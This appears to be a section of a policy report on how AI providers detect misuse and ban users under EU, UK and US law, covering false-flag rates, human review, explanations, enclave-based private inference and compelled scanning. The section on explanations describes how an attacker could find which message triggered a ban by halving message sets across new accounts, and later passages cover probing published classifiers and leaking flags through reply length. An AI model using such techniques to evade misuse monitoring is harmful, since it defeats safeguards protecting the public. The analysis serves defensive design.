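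A controller may still leave such a decision to software in these situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on special category data need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A classifier that closed accounts at signs of suicide risk would probably break that rule.

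An automatic ban for misuse doesn't fit any of the exceptions well. Consent is a weak basis because users can withdraw it. A provider could argue that it must close abusive accounts to run its service, but automating the decision is hardly necessary if staff could check the flags first. Recital 71 mentions laws that allow automated decisions to monitor fraud or keep a service secure, but no EU law appears to allow them for the misuse of AI models.

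The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now leave most significant decisions to software if they inform people and offer human review. They may not do so when they rely on a recognised legitimate interest, so a provider that scans for crime on that basis still needs a person to decide whether to ban a user. Quebec's private-sector law permits automated decisions, but people can ask for the reasons and main factors behind any decision, however minor.

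### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The agency told her her score and outlined its scoring method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

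The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked.

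An AI company could be in the same position as SCHUFA if it sends misuse scores to businesses that build apps on its model, and those businesses close any account with a high score. The AI company has then probably made an automated decision about each user, even though it didn't close any accounts itself.

### How much does losing access matter?

Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list three factors for assessing a decision: how much it affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something.

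A casual user who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch to a competitor in minutes, so a ban probably falls below Article 22's threshold. It might meet the threshold if developers shared their ban lists, or if the provider also reported the user to the police. Small losses may count as well. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month, less than many chatbot subscriptions. The Court assumed that Article 22 applied, but nobody had asked it whether the loss was significant enough, so the case is only weak evidence that small losses count.

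Article 22 protects people, so a company with 50 employees that depends on an API cannot invoke it, even if a ban bankrupts the company, but a freelance programmer who loses the same access can and has a strong case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French authority CNIL, explains that the effect was significant because blocked drivers could not earn money.

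The fine covered both temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber is appealing, and told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the decision stands, an AI provider cannot assume that Article 22 allows an automatic suspension just because a person will review it a few days later.

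When software refuses a researcher access to a restricted biology model, the decision is a borderline case. She loses nothing she already had, but the same is true when software rejects someone's loan or job application, and Recital 71 gives both as examples of significant decisions. The refusal plausibly counts as significant if she needs the model for her work and has no comparable alternative. Relatively few people will apply for such access, so the simplest solution is for a qualified employee to decide each application.

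Blocking a single answer will rarely affect anyone significantly, so Article 22 leaves providers largely free to refuse dangerous requests in real time with classifiers, which is the most urgent part of their work.

### 900 real flags and 100,000 false ones

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

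true flags = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

false flags = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

share of flags that are correct = 900 / 100,899 ≈ 0.9%

Dangerous users are so rare that only about one flagged user in 112 is dangerous, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent users. Catching more dangerous users would barely help, because a classifier that caught all 1,000 would still produce 100,000 false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one innocent user in 111,000. According to Mondaq, a 2025 EDPB draft similarly warned that even small error rates in content moderation can affect tens of thousands of users on the largest platforms.

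Human review removes many errors. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users they see and confirm 95% of the dangerous ones. The last row of the table adds the second model from the biological-weapons example, which removes 99% of false alarms and keeps eight of nine real cases.

| Who decides on the ban | Dangerous users banned | Innocent users banned |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | about 100,000 |
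| Classifier, then a reviewer | 855 | about 1,000 |
| Classifier, second model, then a reviewer | 760 | about 10 |

Even with careful reviewers, the middle arrangement bans more innocent people than dangerous ones. The last row is too optimistic because it was calculated as if each check's errors were independent. If the classifier wrongly flags a virologist's questions, the second model and a hurried reviewer may well make the same mistake. Mistaken bans will therefore fall mainly on people who work with dangerous subjects for good reasons, and who need a way to appeal to someone who understands their field.

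A large company, at least, can afford to have people review the flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,899 flags would take about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. A provider with a hundredth of the users would have about a hundredth of the flags. It is therefore hard to argue that automatic bans are necessary for performing the contract.

How often a flag is correct also affects which responses are proportionate. A flag that is correct 0.9% of the time can justify blocking an answer or sending the conversation to a reviewer, but it is far too unreliable to justify closing an account. If an attack seems to be under way, the provider could suspend the user's access to the dangerous capability until someone reviews the case, and leave the rest of the service available.

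### The Uber and Ola drivers

Article 22 does not apply when a person really makes the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what this requires, in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. One case concerned four Uber drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that most of them received a message with no details of what they had supposedly done.

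Uber said that a specialised team had investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court accepted this in 2021, according to the law firm De Clercq, but the appeal court did not. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court saw no examples of the team talking to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

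Uber had to give the drivers the information behind the decisions. It failed to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it did not comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

An AI provider therefore needs evidence that its reviewers exercise judgement. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch authority said in a 2025 draft that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when necessary. A provider could test this by comparing how often reviewers confirm flags with the expected share of false ones. If 99% of flags are false, competent reviewers should clear nearly all the users they see, and a team that confirms half the flags is probably approving them without reading them. A provider could also add known false alarms to the queue and record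 how many the reviewers catch.

### What a banned user may find out

If a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settled that this includes a right to an explanation of the particular result. A customer had been refused a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, yet the information the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court required the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from giving an explanation.

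The right to an explanation is awkward for AI companies because their engineers often cannot say why a neural network produced a given score. But they can remove messages from the record and run the classifier again to see which ones changed the score. To give a useful explanation, a company might tell a microbiologist that its system closed her account under the biological weapons policy, mainly because of three questions about antibiotic resistance on 3 March. She could then show that she works in a hospital laboratory.

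The Amsterdam court required a similar level of detail. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the relative weight of each. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, whereas in 2020 the Austrian authority had granted an explanation of a partly automated decision. Metikoš prefers the Austrian view, because software can strongly influence a decision that a person formally makes.

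On the Dutch view, a provider that introduces real human review no longer has to explain the classifier's logic. The user can still request a copy of their personal data under Article 15, which would normally include the score and may include the reviewer's notes. In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) restricted Danny Mekić's account after he posted criticism of EU plans to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software had flagged the post as possible child abuse content, according to Pinsent Masons, and Mekić learned of the restriction only when other users could not find his account. X later accepted that the post broke no rules.

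In 2024 a court ordered X to explain the automated decision. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give Mekić extensive access to his data (Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026)). X had blacked out large parts of its internal moderation notes as trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) summarises the ruling as giving companies "no carte blanche" to do this.

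### Do explanations help people evade detection?

The safety objection to explaining a ban is that a dangerous user can learn from the explanation what to change next time. Someone who learns that three questions about antibiotic resistance caused the ban can open another account and word them differently. An organised group could provoke bans on purpose and collect the explanations.

Attackers can learn a good deal from bans even without an explanation. If one of an attacker's 16 messages triggered an automatic ban, the attacker could send eight of them from a new account, see whether a ban follows, and keep halving the list until the message is identified, which would take four attempts. An explanation would spare the attacker these attempts. That matters little if new accounts are easy to get, but a great deal if each one requires a different person's passport.

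Uber and Ola raised a version of this objection, arguing that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine security. The Amsterdam court rejected that argument, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. An AI company would have a stronger argument for secrecy, because help with a biological weapon is much more dangerous than taxi fare fraud. It has three legal ways to withhold some details.

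A provider can explain bans in layers. It can publish the kinds of misuse it looks for, tell a banned user which policy and which messages led to the ban, and withhold its thresholds and test results. This tells an innocent user what to rebut without revealing how close a prompt came to the threshold, which is what an attacker would most like to know. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. An attacker would want that information too, but the Court gave this only as one example of a sufficient explanation, so a provider can choose a safer one.

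If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court based this rule on protecting the rights and freedoms of others, so the same procedure could plausibly protect the potential victims of an attack. It suits a few contested bans, but an authority could not handle 100,000 of them, which is another reason to filter out false flags before banning anyone.

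Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national legislators limit the rights to access and explanation to protect public security, prevent crime or safeguard other people's rights. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and a company cannot create one through its terms of service. Uber and Ola relied on an existing exception in Dutch law that protects the rights of others, but the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, as Metikoš explains. Legislators also cannot decide the balance between competing rights in advance. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A law that let providers withhold details of biological-weapons classifiers, with an authority checking disputed cases, would have a better chance of being upheld.

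### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act can require an explanation even if a person made the decision. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the service applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The duty does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam.

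It is unclear whether this duty covers chatbots, as with the Act's duty to report crimes. The Act also requires an internal complaints system in which software alone may not decide the outcome. That requirement covers only online platforms, which store users' information and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot is not public, but a gallery where users publish their own chatbots or images might be. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaints duty.

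When the DSA and the GDPR both apply, a provider has to comply with both. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) states that suspending an account under the DSA leaves the user's GDPR rights intact. It also advises companies that search voluntarily for illegal content to avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Mekić won under both laws in 2024, in rulings a day apart. A provider could write one notice that satisfies both laws, provided that it describes the user's own case, but a message saying only that the user "violated our policies" would satisfy neither.

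## Confidentiality: running models on data the provider cannot read

Encrypted inference is meant to prevent a provider from reading any of a user's data. Data protection law encourages this, because a provider cannot easily leak or misuse text it has never seen. But encryption also removes much of the information a safety team uses, and a provider that cannot read what a user wrote cannot explain a ban or warn the police.

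Encrypted inference differs from zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to store the prompt but still processes it in readable form on its ordinary servers. A software fault, a dishonest employee or a court order could cause the provider to keep the prompt despite that promise. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that encryption has protected stored data and data crossing a network for years, but the prompt is normally in plain text while the model works on it.

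Encrypted messaging apps keep the keys only on the sender's and recipient's devices. With a chatbot, the provider is often the recipient, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out, so the same encryption would not stop it from reading the messages. To answer messages without being able to read them, providers can use sealed hardware or compute on the encrypted text itself.

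### Trusted execution environments

Before a user's device sends a prompt to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, it has to confirm that the enclave is real and is running the right software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail:

1. *Measurement.* As the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Changing a single line of code would change the hash.
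2. *Attestation.* The user's phone sends a random number. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report containing the software's hash, the phone's random number and a hash of the new public key. It signs with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. *Checking.* The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the software appears in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
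4. *Encryption.* The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the prompt.
5. *Decryption.* The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer and discards the text. The server's main memory stays encrypted throughout, so an operator who copies it gets gibberish.

The random number prevents a fake server from reusing an old report.

Some systems also give a server a key only after it has passed its checks, a step called key release. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes giving a secret key only to servers that pass, and Google's phones communicate only with servers that can prove they hold it. A model's owner can protect its weights in the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the weights arrive encrypted and the enclave receives the key only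 after attestation. Enclaves can therefore also help AI safety by making models harder to steal. A joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers protecting both user data and model weights.

Large models run on graphics chips, which have offered a confidential mode only since Nvidia's H100. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the ordinary processor beside the graphics chip must also be an enclave, because it handles the readable text and the weights. The slowdown is modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s, with smaller losses for larger workloads. On Intel processors without graphics chips, throughput fell by less than 10% and delays grew by less than 20%.

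"Cannot read" is a slight exaggeration. Users have to trust the chip makers, and Meta's threat model excludes collusion with them. The H100 graphics chip does not encrypt its memory or its links to other graphics chips, so Meta relies partly on these being hard to tap. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the provider or its cloud company has.

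Software can fail too. Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's system, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), found that attackers could compromise enclaves by injecting settings, and that the attestation did not guarantee freshness. Meta's current design includes the random number, which addresses the second problem. The audit also found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's software images, so the hashes in the public log were of little use to them because they could not find out which program had produced each hash.

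### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the provider never decrypts the prompt, even inside a chip. It runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt.

A toy scheme shows how this is possible, though it would be easy to break. The user picks a secret number, 1,001, and encrypts a digit m using random numbers r and q:

ciphertext = m + 10 × r + 1,001 × q

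The user decrypts a number by dividing it by 1,001 and reading the last digit of the remainder. Suppose the user's private inputs are 1 and 2, and the provider's model multiplies them by weights of 2 and 3 and adds the results. The correct answer is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.

- The user encrypts 1 as 1 + 10 × 4 + 1,001 × 57 = 57,098.
- The user encrypts 2 as 2 + 10 × 7 + 1,001 × 83 = 83,155.
- The provider computes 2 × 57,098 + 3 × 83,155 = 363,661.
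- The user divides 363,661 by 1,001, gets a remainder of 298 and reads the last digit, 8.

The provider has done the calculation without learning the inputs or the answer. But each operation enlarges the random part that hides the digits. If the provider multiplied the two ciphertexts together, the hidden value would be 41 × 72 = 2,952. That is more than 1,001, so the user would get a remainder of 950 and read 0 instead of 2. Real schemes avoid this by periodically refreshing the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping that takes a lot of computation. Language models need it often because they repeatedly multiply together numbers derived from the prompt.

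Tinfoil (2025), a company that sells enclave-based inference, says the slowdown is several orders of magnitude and calls the method a non-starter for AI. Tinfoil has an interest in that conclusion, but published measurements support it for now. In *THOR* (2025), Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small model from 2018. *Cachemir* (2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generates. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. Without encryption, the same model can generate dozens of tokens a second.

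| | Zero data retention | Trusted execution environment | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt is readable | The provider's ordinary servers | Inside the enclave | Only the user's device |
| What the user has to trust | The provider's promise | The chip makers and the approved software | The mathematics and the user's own device |
| Speed | Normal | Up to about 20% slower in 2025 tests | Thousands of times slower |
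| Whether the provider can get a misuse flag | Yes | Yes, if the software releases one | Only if the user's device decrypts it |

### Private inference in use

Every large deployment relies on enclaves or similar hardware. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the system would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple promises that its staff have no privileged access to running servers, that nobody can target a particular user, and that researchers can inspect the software. The announcement does not mention monitoring for misuse.

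Google uses Private AI Compute for some features of its Pixel phones, such as suggestions and summaries of recordings (Google's *Private AI Compute*). Its technical brief rules out human access to the data even in an emergency. Google sees anonymous statistics and can limit how much each device uses the service, but the brief does not mention screening prompts for misuse. The systems' intended uses may explain this gap for both companies, since summarising a recording carries little risk compared with running an open-ended chatbot.

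Meta's Private Processing system is designed to run AI models on data that Meta cannot read. It began with message summaries and writing help, and now also supports Incognito Chat, available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026). Classifiers inside the system's enclave can check what users write, but the system is designed so that Meta cannot see the results. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the chatbot steers users towards helpful information, then refuses to answer and eventually stops responding (Good Morning America).

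*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing the service with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. OpenAI describes it as an alpha version and has not announced a price. The company sells it alongside Private Safety Processing, the misuse-detection system it previewed in August. OpenAI also has a long-term plan to encrypt consumers' ChatGPT messages so that they are inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". The plan includes automated detection of safety problems and would make an exception to the encryption so that a small team could review the most serious cases.

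Anthropic has published its design paper but has not announced a comparable service. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leave the logs with the customer, protect stored data but do not by themselves hide a prompt while the model runs. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

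Smaller companies compete more directly on privacy. The Canadian developer Cohere added enclaves to its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to Kerner, Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can confirm the software does not log or leak data. Without logs, Cohere could not search past requests for misuse.

### What the law rewards

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and names encryption as an example. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. What both articles require depends partly on the state of the art and the cost, so the duty grows as the technology gets cheaper. A regulator could not reasonably expect a hospital to wait eight hours for an answer under homomorphic encryption. An enclave that reduces throughput by 4–8% is much harder to reject as too expensive, particularly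 for health data.

Encryption also reduces a company's duties after a breach. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a controller does not have to inform the people affected if the thief cannot read the stolen data. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the controller may not have to notify the authority either, if the encryption is strong, the key is safe and another copy of the data exists. In the United States, HIPAA's breach notification rule applies only to health information that is not properly encrypted or destroyed. These exemptions would not help a provider if an attacker broke into its enclave, because the attacker could then read the data.

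The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance in 2023 on privacy-enhancing technologies, including enclaves and homomorphic encryption. The regulator recommended that organisations sharing large amounts of personal data consider adopting such technologies within five years. It also warned that they do not make unlawful processing lawful. For example, a company with no lawful basis for collecting patients' records still has none if it analyses them in an enclave.

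Scanning inside an enclave could eventually make it harder to justify scanning that relies on readable logs. If a classifier inside an enclave worked as well as one connected to a readable log, the log would no longer be necessary, and the provider could not rely on legitimate interests to keep it. For now, the provider can argue that the enclave classifier is less effective, because nobody can check its alarms or study what it missed.

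### Is the provider still a processor?

Suppose the hospital in Lyon, as controller, sends patients' notes to a model in an enclave. The provider might cite the SRB ruling to argue that the notes are not personal data in its hands, because it cannot read them, and that it is therefore not even a processor.

The GDPR's definition of processing includes storage and does not require anyone to read the data. In one example, the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on controllers and processors treat a company that only hosts encrypted data for an employer as a processor. US health regulators similarly advised in 2016 that HIPAA covers a cloud company that stores encrypted health records, even if the company lacks the key.

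The provider's argument is weak for enclaves, because its own machines decrypt the notes using software that it wrote and can replace, and it usually knows which customer sent them. The argument is stronger for homomorphic encryption, where the provider can never read the notes, and the SRB ruling came after the Board's guidelines. But the data are still personal for the hospital, which will want a contract that governs anyone handling them. A sensible provider would sign a processor contract in both cases, because doing so is a small burden and avoids the dispute.

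A company that offers private inference directly to consumers is probably a controller. The Court of Justice held in two 2018 cases, about Facebook fan pages and Jehovah's Witnesses' notes on the people they visited, that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data. By the same reasoning, a provider that requires every prompt to pass through its misuse classifier has decided why and how to process the prompts, even if it never sees them. It therefore needs a lawful basis for the scan, although the balancing test should be easier to pass when no employee can read the conversation.

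### What safety teams lose and keep

The losses depend on how private the provider makes the system. In Meta's and Google's designs, safety teams lose three things:

- *Stored examples.* Engineers cannot study a new jailbreak that got past the classifier, or use it to train the next version. They have to rely on invented prompts, outside testers and users who choose to report a conversation.
- *Patterns over time and across accounts.* Meta's servers keep nothing between requests, and the phone sends the earlier conversation with each new message. A classifier could therefore assess one long conversation. It could not connect the 12 suspicious requests in the storage example if the user started a new chat for each, and nobody could see that five accounts were working on the same project.
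- *Evidence.* If a conversation contributes to a death, neither the company nor a court may be able to find out what the chatbot wrote. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline raises this concern about Incognito Chat. WhatsApp lets users record their use of Private Processing and export it, but the feature is off by default and leaves out deleted messages.

OpenAI's employees could discuss Jesse Van Rootselaar's posts because they could read them. In a system like Meta's, where the provider cannot read the data, nobody would have known there was anything to discuss. A company might find this attractive because it cannot be blamed for ignoring a warning it never received, but it could still be blamed for choosing a design that excluded warnings.

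Other controls still work, including the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Meta's guardrails err on the side of refusing, according to the BBC report. Refusals matter more when there is no monitoring, but Goemans and colleagues argue that safeguards tied to the model weaken as more capability comes from outside it. They recommend more monitoring after release, which encrypted inference makes harder.

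The provider can also still enforce rate limits without learning who the user is. In Google's system, a separate server checks the device and gives it anonymous tokens, and the enclave accepts a request only with a valid token. This restricts attacks that try hundreds of versions of a prompt, but the provider cannot ban the attacker because the token is not linked to an account.

Business services usually keep more records, including who pays and how much they use, but these reveal little about content. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a company renting out computing power cannot learn what data a customer trained a model on without seeing the customer's code and data. Similarly, an unusual spike in prompts at 3 a.m. might come from an attack or from a customer working to a deadline, and usage records may not show which.

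Some text can also leave the enclave. If a user of Meta's system asks about recent news, the model may write up to five web searches of no more than 100 characters each and send them through Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Meta does not attach the user's identity to these searches, so it could see a search for a nerve agent's ingredients but not which user prompted it.

### A classifier that releases only a flag

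A compromise is to run the misuse classifier inside the enclave and send the provider only a warning that a conversation looks dangerous. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends OpenAI a safety signal that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) calls narrowly defined. With Meta's classifiers, the results never leave the enclave.

#### What the flag reveals

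A flag contains far less information than a conversation, but it is still personal data, like any misuse score linked to an account, and can be sensitive. Not being flagged reveals almost nothing about a person, because nearly everyone's conversations go unflagged.

The danger grows if the provider can change what the classifier looks for. Each flag answers one yes-or-no question, and the provider could make that question whether the user is pregnant, belongs to a union or plans to attend a protest. If it changed the question for each of a user's next 20 messages, the answers could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). To prevent this, the enclave should run the same classifier for everyone, change it rarely and limit the number of flags it can send. Meta's system already makes it difficult to give one person different software, because an outside relay hides the user's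 IP address while the system selects a server.

Flags can also leak by accident. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system did not disguise the length of the model's output. If the model gives dangerous requests a short standard refusal, someone who sees only the size of the encrypted reply may be able to guess that the classifier flagged the request.

#### Who checks false alarms?

In the biological weapons example, about 108 conversations remained each day after the second filter, and only eight of them were real cases. If both filters ran inside an enclave, about 93% of the flags that reached the provider would be wrong, and its staff could not read the conversations to find out which.

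A provider that can see safety flags but not the data behind them is limited in how it may act on them. If it closes an account because of a flag, a human reviewer has no other evidence to assess, so the decision is in substance automated and Article 22 of the GDPR may apply. The provider could lawfully respond in milder ways, such as blocking the answer, slowing the account down or asking the user to verify their identity before using the model for biology.

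For anything more serious, someone has to see the text. There are a few candidates:

- *The user.* The provider could offer to lift a restriction if the user releases the conversation. An innocent microbiologist might well agree, though she would be giving up her patients' privacy as well as her own.
- *The customer's staff.* A company can review its employees' flagged conversations, but it is a poor judge if it is behind the misuse.
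- *An outside reviewer.* The enclave could encrypt flagged conversations so that only an independent body can open them. This would restore real human review, at the price of an exception to the promise that nobody can read the text.

The outside reviewer seems best for the most serious risks, provided that the provider tells users about the exception beforehand and publishes how often the reviewer opens a conversation. Blocking the answer is enough for ordinary rule-breaking.

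#### How users can check the classifier

Attestation proves that the enclave runs a particular classifier, but not that the classifier looks only for weapons. Publishing the classifier would address this, but it would also let attackers test prompts against their own copy until one passed.

Meta shares its program code with eligible researchers but keeps its models and their instructions private. It logs a hash of each private file, including the thresholds for its safety checks. Outsiders can therefore tell that Meta has replaced a model, but not how the new one behaves differently. NCC Group (2025), which audited the message summary feature, describes Cloudflare's log and the outside relay run by Fastly as key parts of the system. These companies can help confirm that Meta uses the software it has logged, but they do not test what its classifiers detect.

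An auditor could fill this gap by testing the secret classifier on innocent conversations about politics, religion and health as well as on dangerous prompts, then signing a statement with the classifier's hash and error rates. The user's phone would accept only a classifier with a signed statement. An enclave could also protect the developer's secrets during the tests. Users would still have to trust the auditor, and a classifier trained to react to one rare phrase could pass almost any test. But the audit would give users much better evidence than a company's assurance that its classifier is harmless.

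### Could a state require scanning?

If providers move to encrypted inference, a government may want to require a classifier in every enclave. The closest European judgment is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024.

Russian law required messaging services to store everyone's messages for six months and records about them for a year, and to give the security service the means to decrypt the messages. In 2017 the security service demanded the means to decrypt the messages of six Telegram users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused because the users' chats were end-to-end encrypted, and it could open them only by weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the demand.

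The Court found a violation of the right to private life. It objected to the storage of everyone's messages and to the security service's direct access to them without adequate safeguards. It accepted that a backdoor for six suspects would affect all users, including those who posed no threat, and could enable routine and indiscriminate surveillance. It held that requiring the decryption of end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, and noted that investigators have other methods.

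An order to build a master key into an enclave would very probably fail for the same reason. It is less clear whether the judgment also rules out a compulsory classifier. Supporters could argue that the classifier needs no master key, gives the authorities no conversations and does not weaken the encryption. They could also point out that Telegram users were writing to each other, whereas a chatbot's user is asking a company's product for help, and a state can require a company to make its product refuse to design a pathogen.

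Opponents would reply that encryption is valuable because it keeps others from learning what people write, and that a classifier that reports users defeats that purpose without breaking the encryption. This argument comes from the debate about scanning on users' devices. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and other prominent security researchers warned that such scanning would give governments a tool for searching everyone's private data, which they could easily extend from abuse images to political material. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. That year Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended the general approach, arguing that scanning on devices could protect children without weakening encryption if services designed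 it carefully for particular harms.

Some of the objections are weaker for an enclave. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its matching software from iPhones and produced harmless images that fooled it. An attacker cannot extract a classifier from an enclave so easily. An enclave also does not search files the user never meant to share. But the risk of expansion is at least as great, because a government could order a change to a secret classifier, and the public log would show only a new hash.

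EU law is similar. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only during a genuine and serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. Permanently scanning what people write is more intrusive, even if only software reads it. A compulsory classifier that reports users would therefore be hard to defend in the EU outside an emergency. One that only blocks the answer, as Meta's can, would be much easier to defend, because neither the state nor the company learns anything about the user. But it would also do less for safety, since the user could try again elsewhere.

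The United Kingdom has come closest to testing this. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require user-to-user services to use approved technology to detect child abuse material, even in private messages. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers said Ofcom could use the power only once suitable technology existed. The power does not cover weapons, and most conversations with a chatbot probably fall outside it.

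In the United States, searches that the law compels companies to carry out may count as government searches under the Fourth Amendment. De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that might help a monitoring law survive a constitutional challenge. Software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and the law would prohibit bulk transmission of unflagged conversations. Police could not use what they received for any other purpose, an independent board would watch for expansion, and users could sue over improper access. An enclave could enforce the first two safeguards technically, so that breaking them would require new software that outsiders could notice. The limit on police use would still depend on the courts, because an enclave cannot control how a flag is used after sending it.

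## Joint responsibility: models controlled by several parties

An enclave can hide a prompt from the provider, but the provider usually still decides alone which model runs inside it. Under shared model governance, several parties control the model together. This affects their legal responsibility, because organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data share responsibility for that data, even if one of them never sees it.

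### Ways of sharing control

A neural network processes its input in layers, so two parties can each keep some of the layers. The party with the early layers passes its results to the other, which finishes the calculation. Neither can run the model alone, but either could try to rebuild the missing part by retraining. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, measured how hard this is. They wiped one part of a trained network, retrained it with access to all the original training data, and calculated

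hardness = cost of regaining a level of performance / cost of first reaching it

A hardness of 0 means splitting gives no protection, and a hardness of 1 means the attacker might as well train a new model. For two image-recognition networks, regaining full performance took about 40% as much training as the original. Regaining lower levels of performance was often much faster, and the number of missing weights made little difference. The researchers tried only a few retraining methods, so a real attacker might need less than 40%.

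An attacker could also leave the group and rejoin under false names until it had collected every layer. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence. At regular intervals, neighbouring parties agree on a random matrix T. One multiplies its weights V by T, and the other multiplies its weights U by the inverse of T:

(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

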